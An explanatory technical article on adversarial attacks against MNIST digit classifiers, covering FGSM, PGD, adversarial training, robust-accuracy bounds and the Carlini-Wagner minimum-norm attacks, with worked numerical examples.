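# How PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks defeat accurate MNIST classifiers, and what MNIST robustness scores measure

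## The classifier, the attacker and the score

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes a picture slightly so that the classifier puts it in the wrong class. Researchers have long tested such attacks on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Ordinary neural networks classify about 99% of its test images correctly, but lose nearly all of that accuracy under attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that reached 99.2%. When they made one calculated change to every test image, within a fixed limit per pixel, its accuracy fell to 6.4%. A second network, trained on attacked images, still classified more than 89% correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. Interpreting either score under attack requires knowing which changes the attacker could make and how thoroughly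 the attacker searched among them.

### Ten digits in 784 pixels

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain that they built it from two collections of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one written by Census Bureau employees and the other, which is harder to read, by high-school students. Each collection supplies half of the training set and half of the test set, and no writer appears in both the training and test sets. They resized each black-and-white digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in a field of 28 by 28. The resizing smoothed the edges of the strokes, which produced the grey pixels.

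Pixel values run from 0 for background to 255 for full ink. Researchers who study attacks usually divide them by 255, so an image becomes a list $x$ of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. Each image has a label $y$ from 0 to 9.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets right. Error rates in MNIST's own results table range from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.23%, or 23 errors in 10,000 images, for a committee of 35 convolutional networks (networks that apply the same small filters all over the image). A classifier with a clean accuracy of about 99% or more is near-saturated, meaning its score has almost no room left to rise. The term refers to the score, not to pixel values. Most MNIST pixels are also close to one end of their scale, which is why *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) calls the images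 "essentially binary".

### From pixels to a loss

A neural network turns the 784 pixel values into ten raw scores, one for each digit, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and most layers then apply a simple nonlinear function. The ten raw scores are the logits, $z_0$ to $z_9$. The prediction, $c(x)$, is the digit with the largest logit. To get probabilities out of the logits, the network applies the softmax function, which makes every score positive and then divides by the total:

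$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a picture of a 7 produces a logit of 6 for the 7, 3 for the 1 and 0 for each of the other eight digits. The exponentials are about 403.4 for the 7, 20.1 for the 1 and 8 for the other digits combined, which add up to 431.5. Dividing each digit's exponential by this total gives probabilities of 0.935 for the 7, 0.047 for the 1 and about 0.002 for each of the others.

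Training needs a measure of how bad an answer is, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct digit:

$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y$$

The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) derives this loss from maximum likelihood, so the weights that minimise it are those that make the training labels most probable. For the 7 above, the loss is 0.067. If the probability of the correct digit is above 0.5, the network's answer must be right. If it is below 0.1, the loss is above 2.3 and the answer must be wrong, because the other nine digits share more than 0.9 and at least one of them has more than 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.5, the answer depends on how the other digits divide the remainder. The loss rises smoothly where the error count jumps, so an attacker can increase it in small steps.

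The direction uphill is the gradient, a list of slopes. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) works through the first half of the calculation: the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability of that digit, minus 1 if the digit is the correct one. For the picture of the 7 this gives −0.065 for the 7's logit, +0.047 for the 1's and +0.002 for each of the rest. The chain rule then carries these slopes back to the pixels:

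$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k=0}^{9} \big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\big)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 otherwise. The gradient has 784 entries, one per pixel, and each gives the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets darker. A step along the gradient lowers the 7's logit relative to the others, mainly the 1's.

Training uses backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing slopes through many layers, to find the gradient with respect to the weights. The attacker uses the same algorithm to find the gradient with respect to the image, keeping the weights fixed. This takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

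### What the attacker may do

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". It now commonly means an image $x' = x + \delta$ that the network misclassifies and that lies within a small distance of a correctly classified image $x$. As *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains, this definition assumes that a small enough change, by the chosen measure of distance, leaves the true class unchanged. Otherwise the network's new answer might be correct.

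Calculating the gradient requires access to the network's internals. A white-box attacker may use the architecture, the weights and the gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the answers. White-box access is a generous assumption, but NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives the main reason for making it, which is to test a system against the worst adversary it could meet. Carlini and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a designer should never count on the attacker's ignorance of the design. A network that truly withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, but a network that withstands black-box attackers may still fail against white-box ones.

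Attackers also have different goals. A targeted attack must make the network give one particular wrong answer, such as a 3 for a picture of a 7, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong answer and is therefore easier. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) treat the untargeted attack as a quicker and often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack for every wrong class (nine on MNIST) and keeping the result closest to the original image.

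The literature mostly uses three measures of the size of a change $\delta$ to an image. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of pixels that changed. Turning one pixel from pure background to full ink has size 1 in all three, but shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 has size 0.3 in L∞, 8.4 in L2 and 784 in L0.

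The budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed in the stated norm. Mądry and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST, which lets the attacker change every pixel at once by up to 0.3, about 76 of the original 255 grey levels, as long as the values stay between 0 and 1. The single-pixel change above would exceed this budget. A budget is meaningless without its norm, and Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three norms perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

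### A worst case inside an average

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. For $N$ test images,

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf{1}\big[c(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big],$$

where $x_i+\delta$ must remain a valid image. The bracket is worth 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum is the worst case: one harmful $\delta$ among all the permitted ones is enough to turn the image's contribution to 0. Only then does the average run over the test set. With ε = 0 the formula gives the clean accuracy, and as ε grows the value can only fall or stay level.

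The minimum makes this quantity different in kind from accuracy on noisy images. Szegedy and colleagues tested an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units and a test error of 1.54%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on the training images. Changes computed to cause errors made the network misclassify every one of those images, even though the changes were smaller than the noise, at an average of 0.065 per pixel (root mean square), or about 1.8 in L2. More random sampling would not have ruled out such errors. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

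### Fixed budget or minimum distance

An attacker can put two different questions to a network. One fixes the budget in advance: is there any change within ε that makes the network wrong? Since the error count is flat almost everywhere and offers no slope to follow, the attacker usually maximises a loss instead, looking for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y).$$

The other question leaves the budget open and asks for the smallest change that works:

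$$d(x) = \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad c(x+\delta)\neq y.$$

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks into two families on this basis. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) belong to the first. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack belongs to the second, as does the original procedure of Szegedy and colleagues, who minimised the L2 length of the change while requiring the classifier to output a chosen wrong label.

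An image is robust at budget ε exactly when its minimum distance $d(x)$ is larger than ε, so robust accuracy at ε is the share of images with $d(x) > \varepsilon$. The minimum distances for the whole test set therefore give robust accuracy at any budget, including one chosen afterwards. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) credits minimum-norm attacks with this advantage. A fixed-budget result gives robust accuracy at only one value of ε. If an attack succeeds at 0.3, the result doesn't show whether 0.1 would have been enough.

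### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Nobody can calculate the minimum in the robust-accuracy formula by trying every case. Even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be $2^{784}$ images to check, a number with 237 digits. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) takes the usual approach, which is to run an attack, count the images the classifier still labels correctly, and treat that count as an upper bound on the number of robust images.

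The score is an upper bound on robustness because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. When an attack succeeds, it produces a counterexample that anyone can check by measuring the change and running the network once on the altered image, and no later experiment can overturn it. A failure shows only that this attack, with these settings, found nothing. There may have been nothing to find, or the attack may have taken steps of the wrong size or stopped too early.

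The network might classify ten test images correctly before any attack. One attack might then fool it on four of them, and a better attack with the same budget might fool it on seven.

| Attack | Images on which it succeeds | Robust accuracy is at most |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| Second | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 30% |
| Either | 1 to 8 | 20% |

The network's robust accuracy was at most 30% all along, and the 60% in the first row was a loose upper bound. The weaker attack is still useful because it fooled the network on image 1, where the stronger one failed. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) scores networks in this way, using four attacks and counting an image as lost if any of them succeeds. Neither attack in the table fooled the network on images 9 and 10, so the true figure could be 20%, 10% or 0%.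 Only a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted change to an image fools the network, could establish a lower bound above 0%.

Stronger attacks also lower the bound in real results. For the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images, the bound at an L∞ budget of 0.3 was 95.6% under FGSM, which takes a single step, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starting points per image. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a much wider gap for an MNIST network adversarially trained against L∞ changes. A new attack brought that network's bound for L2 changes more than 22 percentage points below the one from a heavy PGD run.

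The same caution applies to minimum distances. If an attack finds a harmful change of length 1.5, the true minimum is at most 1.5 and may be much smaller.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop: at each step an attack alters the current batch of training images, and the weights then move so as to lower the loss on the altered images with their original labels. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

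$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images and labels. The inner maximum is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. A small value of the whole expression would rule out nearly all harmful changes within the budget, but only if the inner maximum is the real one. In practice an attack supplies it, and the loss that an attack reaches may lie well below the largest loss within the budget.

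## FGSM and PGD: raising the loss within a fixed budget

FGSM approximates the inner maximum with the least computation, using one gradient and one step. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014, partly to make adversarial training practical. The earlier attack by Szegedy and colleagues solved a constrained optimisation problem for every image, which took too long to repeat throughout training. PGD replaces FGSM's single large step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient before each.

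### One step to a corner

Let $g = \nabla_x L(x,y)$ be the gradient at the unmodified image. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately linear in δ:

$$L(x+\delta,\,y)\;\approx\; L(x,y)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

FGSM finds the exact maximum of the right-hand side within an L∞ budget. Such a budget limits each pixel separately, so a change to one pixel uses up none of the allowance for the others, and the attacker can treat every term of the sum on its own. With $|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$, the term $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ is +ε for a positive slope and −ε for a negative one. In both cases it equals $\varepsilon|g_i|$. The best change and the resulting gain are therefore

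$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\qquad \text{gain}=\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 ,$$

where $\|g\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute slopes. The set of all changes within the budget, known as the L∞ ball, has the shape of a cube, and FGSM jumps from its centre to one of its corners.

For a three-pixel image with the gradient (2, −1, 0.5) and a budget of 0.1, FGSM changes the pixels by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the linearised loss rises by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. Scaling the gradient down until its largest entry fits the budget would change the pixels by (0.1, −0.05, 0.025) and raise the linearised loss by only 0.2625. The sign step raises it more because it changes every pixel by the full 0.1, even where the gradient is small.

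Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. If a background pixel is at 0 and its slope is negative, the attacker can't lower it, so it adds nothing to the gain. Clipping the result to this range still maximises the linearised loss exactly, since each pixel has a shorter interval to move in, but the gain is smaller than $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$.

The formula also explains why many tiny changes can have a large effect. With $n$ pixels and an average slope magnitude of $m$, the gain is $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. For 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the gain is 196$m$, ignoring clipping. Random noise of ±0.25 per pixel is just as large in L∞, but its effects mostly cancel. If all the slopes have magnitude $m$, the noise typically changes the linearised loss by about 7$m$ and is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

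### When one step is enough

For some classifiers, such as logistic regression, the linear calculation gives the true worst case. Logistic regression separates two classes with a weighted sum $w\cdot x+b$, and its loss depends only on the margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$, where $y$ is +1 or −1. The loss rises whenever the margin falls. No change within the budget can lower the margin by more than $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and FGSM lowers it by exactly that much. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unmodified images and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

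Extra steps would not help here, because the slopes have the same signs everywhere. Every small step moves the image toward the same corner, where it then stays.

With ten classes this is no longer quite true, even if all the logits are linear in the pixels. The gradient is then a combination of the ten weight vectors, in proportions that depend on the class probabilities. These probabilities change as the image moves, so the slope for a pixel can change sign on the way to the corner. In the 2014 experiments, FGSM with ε = 0.25 still caused errors on 99.9% of MNIST test images for a one-layer softmax classifier and on 89.4% for a maxout network, a deeper model whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

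Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption. Many common networks are exactly linear within each of many small regions, and their slope changes where two regions meet. The study found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the network is markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This result weakens their explanation, but FGSM can still work without the loss being linear all the way to the corner, as long as the gradient signs computed at the starting point remain a good enough guide.

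### Where one step fails

Suppose changing a single pixel by $\delta$ raises the loss by $\delta-2.5\delta^2$, and the budget ε is 0.3. The slope at the starting point is 1, so FGSM takes the full step to 0.3. The linear approximation predicts a gain of 0.3, but the actual gain is 0.3 − 0.225 = 0.075. The slope, $1-5\delta$, reaches zero at δ = 0.2, where the gain is 0.1. An attacker who takes steps of 0.01 and checks the slope each time reaches that point after twenty steps and stops. If the network's answer changes at a gain of 0.09, FGSM misses an adversarial example well inside the budget.

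Here a shorter FGSM step would have worked. With two or more pixels, there may be no good step length at all, because the best move for one pixel can depend on where the others have gone. Let the gain be

$$\delta_1+0.1\,\delta_2-\delta_1\delta_2 ,$$

again with ε = 0.3. At the start both slopes are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels. But the slope for the second pixel is $0.1-\delta_1$, which turns negative as soon as the first pixel has risen by more than 0.1. From then on the second pixel should go down.

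| Attack | $\delta_1$ | $\delta_2$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.240 |
| 40 steps of 0.01 from the centre | 0.30 | −0.19 | 0.338 |
| 51 or more steps of 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.360 |

The gain never exceeds 0.24 on the line from the centre to the FGSM corner. The small steps first move the second pixel up to 0.1, in the wrong direction, and then back down. Forty steps are too few for this detour, although forty steps of 0.01 would be more than enough to move the pixel straight from 0 to −0.3.

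### PGD step by step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned FGSM into an iterated attack called the basic iterative method. They started from the unmodified image, and at each step they moved every pixel by one grey level out of 255 and clipped the result to the budget. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in grey levels, so a budget of 16 meant 20 steps. They chose this rule heuristically, to let the image reach the limit of the budget while keeping the computation manageable.

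Mądry and colleagues recognised this procedure as projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation under constraints. The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing on the loss itself. In the form now usual for an L∞ budget, it runs as follows:

1. Add to each pixel a random number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
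2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image. Add α, the step size, to every pixel with a positive slope and subtract α from every pixel with a negative one.
3. Project the image back into the ball: if a pixel is now more than ε away from its original value, move it to the nearest value that the budget allows.
4. Clip all pixels to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.
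6. Restart from step 1 with new random numbers, as many times as the computing budget permits.
7. Count the image as robust only if the network classifies the result of every run correctly.

Steps 2 to 4 fit into one formula, in which $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $x$ the original:

$$x^{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{[x-\varepsilon,\;x+\varepsilon]}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

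With ε = 0.3, a pixel that starts at 0.9 can take any value from 0.6 to 1. If a gradient step of 0.01 lowers it from 0.605 to 0.595, projection returns it to 0.6. If a step of the same size raises it from 0.995 to 1.005, clipping returns it to 1.

An L2 budget changes two of these steps. The attack uses the gradient divided by its length instead of the gradient's signs, and if the whole change has a Euclidean length above ε, projection shrinks it to ε. All pixels share the L2 budget, so pixels that affect the loss more should get more of it.

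### The settings on MNIST

The code that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) released for their MNIST network has five settings for the attack. They trained the network with the values below.

| Setting | Name in the code | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | `epsilon` | 0.3 |
| Number of steps | `k` | 40 |
| Step size | `a` | 0.01 |
| Starting point | `random_start` | random point within the budget |
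| Loss | `loss_func` | cross-entropy |

The alternative to cross-entropy in this code is the CW loss, a difference between logits that comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Mądry and colleagues chose sign steps because they make the step size easier to set. A step along the raw gradient could be tiny for one image and huge for another, depending on how steep the loss is there. With signs, every pixel with a nonzero slope moves by exactly 0.01 in each step, so the farthest it can travel is the number of steps times 0.01.

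Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel up to 0.4. That is enough to take it from the centre of the ball to its edge, 0.3 away, but may not be enough after a random start, which can leave the pixel near the wrong edge of a ball 0.6 wide. A hundred steps can move it up to 1.0, more than the full width. On the adversarially trained network, going from 40 to 100 steps with a single random start lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%.

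Most MNIST pixels don't need the extra reach, so it may not be the main reason for this improvement. A background pixel at 0 can move only between 0 and 0.3, because lower values are invalid, and a pixel at full ink can move only between 0.7 and 1. Only greys between 0.3 and 0.7, which are rare in this dataset, have the full range of 0.6. A longer run also gives pixels time to reverse when the slopes change, as in the two-pixel example, and lets the loss keep rising slowly after most pixels have reached an edge. The published scores don't separate these effects.

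If the step size is too large, the image jumps back and forth across a maximum. For the loss $\delta-2.5\delta^2$, which peaks at 0.2, steps of 0.03 from zero end up alternating between 0.18 and 0.21. If the step size is too small, the run may not get far enough. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018) warn in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* that small steps are also likely to leave a version of PGD with momentum stuck at a poor local maximum, where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but lower than somewhere else in the ball.

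Random starts and restarts help PGD deal with local maxima, because a run that begins elsewhere may reach a different one. Restarts take much more computation. FGSM needs one gradient per image, while PGD with 100 steps and 20 starts needs 2,000. During training, Mądry and colleagues used a single start per image, because each image comes up many times and gets a new random start each time.

Taking many steps does not guarantee a strong attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* found that the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, except with extremely small step sizes, which don't give better final results. Once the loss has stopped rising, running the attack ten times as long usually adds little.

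### PGD as the inner half of training

Kurakin and colleagues had already published an iterated attack when Mądry and colleagues joined attack and defence in the min-max formula in 2017. That formula was the 2017 paper's contribution, and it implies that a defence can be only as good as the attack used to train it.

Experience with one-step training supports this. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a large network on ImageNet, a collection of colour photographs in a thousand classes. They trained it with a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. At a budget of 16 grey levels, the trained network classified 73.9% of images correctly under the one-step attack, close to its clean accuracy of about 77%, but only 1.5% under the iterated version of the same attack.

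Their paper also describes a failure called label leaking. FGSM computes its step from the true label, and the pattern of pluses and minuses it produces can be regular enough for a network to recognise. A network trained on such images may therefore learn to infer the label from the perturbation. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy on FGSM images above accuracy on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues also found label leaking in the adversarially trained MNIST classifier of 2014, though only in 79 of 10,000 cases at ε = 0.3. The effect vanished with iterated attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. Mądry and colleagues saw the same overfitting when they trained on FGSM images with a large budget, and the resulting networks had no resistance to PGD. They report that with small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD.

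In the outer half of the problem, training holds each attacked image fixed while it adjusts the weights, although the worst-case image changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the gradient is taken at an exact inner maximum, because that gradient gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem also requires a loss with continuous derivatives, and neither condition holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and rely on evidence that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

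### What the loss looks like inside the ball

PGD would be of little use if it regularly stopped far below the true maximum of the loss. A neural network's loss is not concave in the pixels, so it can have many separate peaks, and no general theory guarantees that PGD will find the highest. Mądry and colleagues therefore studied the loss surface experimentally, using ordinary and adversarially trained networks for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

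"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports 20 runs of PGD on the same image, each starting from a random point in the ball. The loss rose in much the same way in every run, flattened after a few steps and ended at similar values. The paper also reports runs from 100,000 random points for each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, with each run continuing until its loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image formed a narrow cluster with no outliers. This held for both standard and adversarially trained networks, but the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

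The ball contains many separate peaks of nearly equal loss, and different runs climbed different ones. The distances between their end points were close to the expected distance between two random points in the ball, which is about 6.9 in L2 for 784 pixels and ε = 0.3. The angles between the changes were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the harmful changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which an FGSM step can never do.

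In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved for a much simpler case that, with high probability, projected gradient ascent quickly comes close to a local maximum on the surface of the ball. Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer and random weights, a squared-error loss, and a small L2 budget. The number of hidden units must also grow as the 2.5th power of the number of inputs. For 784 pixels, that power is about 17 million, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The local maximum may not be the highest one, and the theorem does not cover trained networks or the L∞ cube.

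### The "universal" adversary

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the clustered losses that PGD is a "universal" adversary among first-order attacks, which use only the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.

1. On a given image, PGD runs from different starting points reach local maxima of nearly equal loss.
2. Other attacks that use only gradients will not find significantly higher maxima.
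3. A network that withstands PGD will therefore withstand all first-order attacks.
4. First-order methods dominate practical optimisation in machine learning, so resistance to them covers, in the paper's words, "all current approaches".

Mądry and colleagues compare this with cryptography, which also defines security against an attacker limited to a feasible amount of computation.

The first premise is an observation from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. It limits how common higher peaks can be. If every run from a region holding 0.003% of the ball's volume climbed to such a peak, 100,000 random starts would miss that region only about 5% of the time. But in 784 dimensions, a region can be nearly as wide as the ball and still hold very little of its volume. A cube with sides 98% as long as the ball's holds only about one part in 7.6 million of the volume, so 100,000 random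 starts would have roughly a 1.3% chance of landing in it even once. Mądry and colleagues concede that their experiments do not rule out isolated maxima with much larger losses, and argue only that such maxima are hard for first-order methods to find.

That is the second premise, and it goes beyond the experiment, because all the runs used the same algorithm. The runs may have reached similar losses because the peaks are equally high, or because PGD with a fixed step size tends to stall at that level. *Reliable evaluation* offers evidence for the second explanation. It ran PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, for 1,000 steps on the adversarially trained MNIST network, using seven fixed step sizes from 0.003 to 0.6. At every step size, the loss levelled off below what the paper's own variant, Auto-PGD, reached, and PGD without momentum reached markedly lower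 losses still. Auto-PGD is also a first-order method. It starts with steps of twice the budget, halves them when too few recent steps have raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, and resumes after each halving from the best point so far.

*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) describes a related weakness in PGD, whose successive steps tend to keep moving toward the same local optimum. Its attack combines gradients to vary the search direction more. One 500-step run succeeded about as often as five 100-step runs from random starting points, which suggests that the variety came from the search direction rather than the starting points.

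Higher losses matter only if they cause misclassifications, and on MNIST some did. After their paper, Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack a second network trained in the same way. Zheng and colleagues used a first-order attack that perturbs images in batches of 100 to 200. At each step, the direction for each image depends on the other images' gradients as well as its own, plus a term that pushes the images apart. With 200 steps and 50 random starts, PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 89.49% and the new attack reduced it to 88.79%. The new attack therefore fooled the network on at least 70 test images on which all 50 PGD runs had failed. In Zheng and colleagues' examples, the PGD changes are scattered over the whole picture, while those from the new attack are concentrated around the digit.

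Whether 0.7 percentage points refutes the conjecture depends on what "significantly" means. The conjecture was a good rough forecast for this network. PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts lowered accuracy to 89.62%, and by August 2021, after almost four years of submissions, the best white-box attack on Mądry and colleagues' public leaderboard had lowered it to 88.00%. But the conjecture fails for individual images, because many that the network still classifies correctly under PGD with many restarts are misclassified under another attack.

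The third step of the argument also moves from losses to labels, but the same loss can go with a right or a wrong answer, so an attack that finds no higher loss may still find an error. The fourth premise leaves out attacks that use no gradients, which matters most for networks whose gradients are misleading. One such attack, a random search called Square Attack, lowered accuracy to 88.25% on the same leaderboard.

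### Similar loss curves, different robustness

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) examined whether the height at which PGD's loss levels off summarises a network's robustness, which would make the loss curve a convenient diagnostic. The study used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures in the same 28-by-28 format as MNIST. It compared three copies of a small convolutional network, one trained ordinarily and the other two trained adversarially at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Robust accuracy was measured with 20 PGD steps, each a quarter of the budget, and three restarts. The loss curves came from a single run on each of 3,000 correctly classified images.

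The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. But at ε = 0.2, robust accuracy was 8.35% for the network trained at the smaller budget and 68.24% for the other. Durgule concludes that the average loss along a PGD run doesn't reliably distinguish strong robustness from weak.

However, the comparison mixes two budgets. The loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, about as close as the losses. The figures do show that a loss curve at one budget is a poor guide to robustness at a larger one. The network trained at ε = 0.1 had almost no robust accuracy at ε = 0.2, and its loss curve at 0.1 showed no sign of this. The result comes from one dataset and one small architecture, so it may not hold for other networks.

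Even at a single budget, though, the average loss does not determine the number of errors. Suppose ten images each have a loss of 0.4 after an attack. The correct class then has a probability of 0.67 on each, so the network gets all ten right. If five images instead have a loss of 0.05 and five a loss of 0.75, the average is still 0.4, but the correct class has a probability of only 0.47 on the second five. Another class can then have a higher probability on each of those five, in which case the network gets them all wrong. Durgule used a more direct measure, the number of attack steps before the first wrong answer. Under attack at ε = 0.1, the ordinary network mostly failed at the first step, while the network trained at ε = 0.2 still classified many images correctly after all 20 steps.

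## The Carlini-Wagner attacks: finding the smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD work within a fixed limit on how much the image can change. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner published three attacks that instead look for the smallest change that produces a chosen error, whatever its size. The attacks measure the change with the L2, L∞ and L0 norms respectively, and the L∞ and L0 attacks are based largely on the L2 attack.

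### From a constraint to a penalty

For an image $x$ and a target digit $t$, the attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad\text{such that}\quad c(x+\delta)=t \ \text{ and }\ x+\delta\in[0,1]^{784}.$$

The second condition keeps the pixels valid. The first gives gradient descent no slope to follow, since the predicted digit changes only in jumps. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a penalty, a function $f$ that is zero or negative when the network answers $t$ and positive otherwise. They then add the penalty to the distance:

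$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta)\quad\text{such that}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^{784}.$$

The positive constant $c$, which is unrelated to the prediction $c(x)$, sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance. The earlier attack by Szegedy and colleagues had the same form, but used cross-entropy as the penalty and multiplied the distance, rather than the penalty, by the constant.

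A one-dimensional case shows what the constant does. Suppose the attacker controls a single number δ, and the correct digit's logit exceeds the target's by 3 − 2δ. The two logits are equal at δ = 1.5, so this is the smallest change that works, if a tie counts as success. With the logit gap as the penalty, the objective is

$$\delta^2 + c\cdot\max(3-2\delta,\,0).$$

When δ is below 1.5, the objective's slope is 2δ − 2c, which reaches zero at δ = c. If c is less than 1.5, the minimum is therefore at δ = c, where the gap is still positive and the attack fails. If c is 1.5 or more, the objective falls until δ = 1.5, then rises because the penalty is zero and only the distance remains. The minimum is therefore at δ = 1.5, the smallest change that works, however large c is.

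This depends on the kink in the penalty at zero. A smooth substitute such as softplus, $\log(1+e^u)$, keeps decreasing as the target's lead widens, even after the network has changed its answer, so only one value of c gives the smallest change.

| c | Minimum with $\max(3-2\delta,0)$ | Minimum with softplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 (fails) | 0.45 (fails) |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.06 (fails) |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
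| 10 | 1.50 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 3.20 |

With the first penalty, any large c puts the true minimum in the right place, but gradient descent has to reach it in steps, and too large a c makes them overshoot. With c = 2 and steps of 0.01 times the slope, δ climbs from 0 to 1.5 in about 70 steps and then stays within 0.03 of it. With c = 100, the first step takes δ straight to 2. The distance term then pulls δ slowly back, and as soon as it drops below 1.5, the penalty pushes it out to about 3.45.

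In one dimension the attacker can keep the best point found along the way. With 784 pixels, a large c also affects the direction of each step. The image moves wherever the penalty falls fastest, almost regardless of distance, and may cross into the target's region far from the nearest crossing point. Carlini and Wagner call such steps "overly-greedy". An optimiser that evens out step lengths doesn't fix this, because the penalty still dominates the direction.

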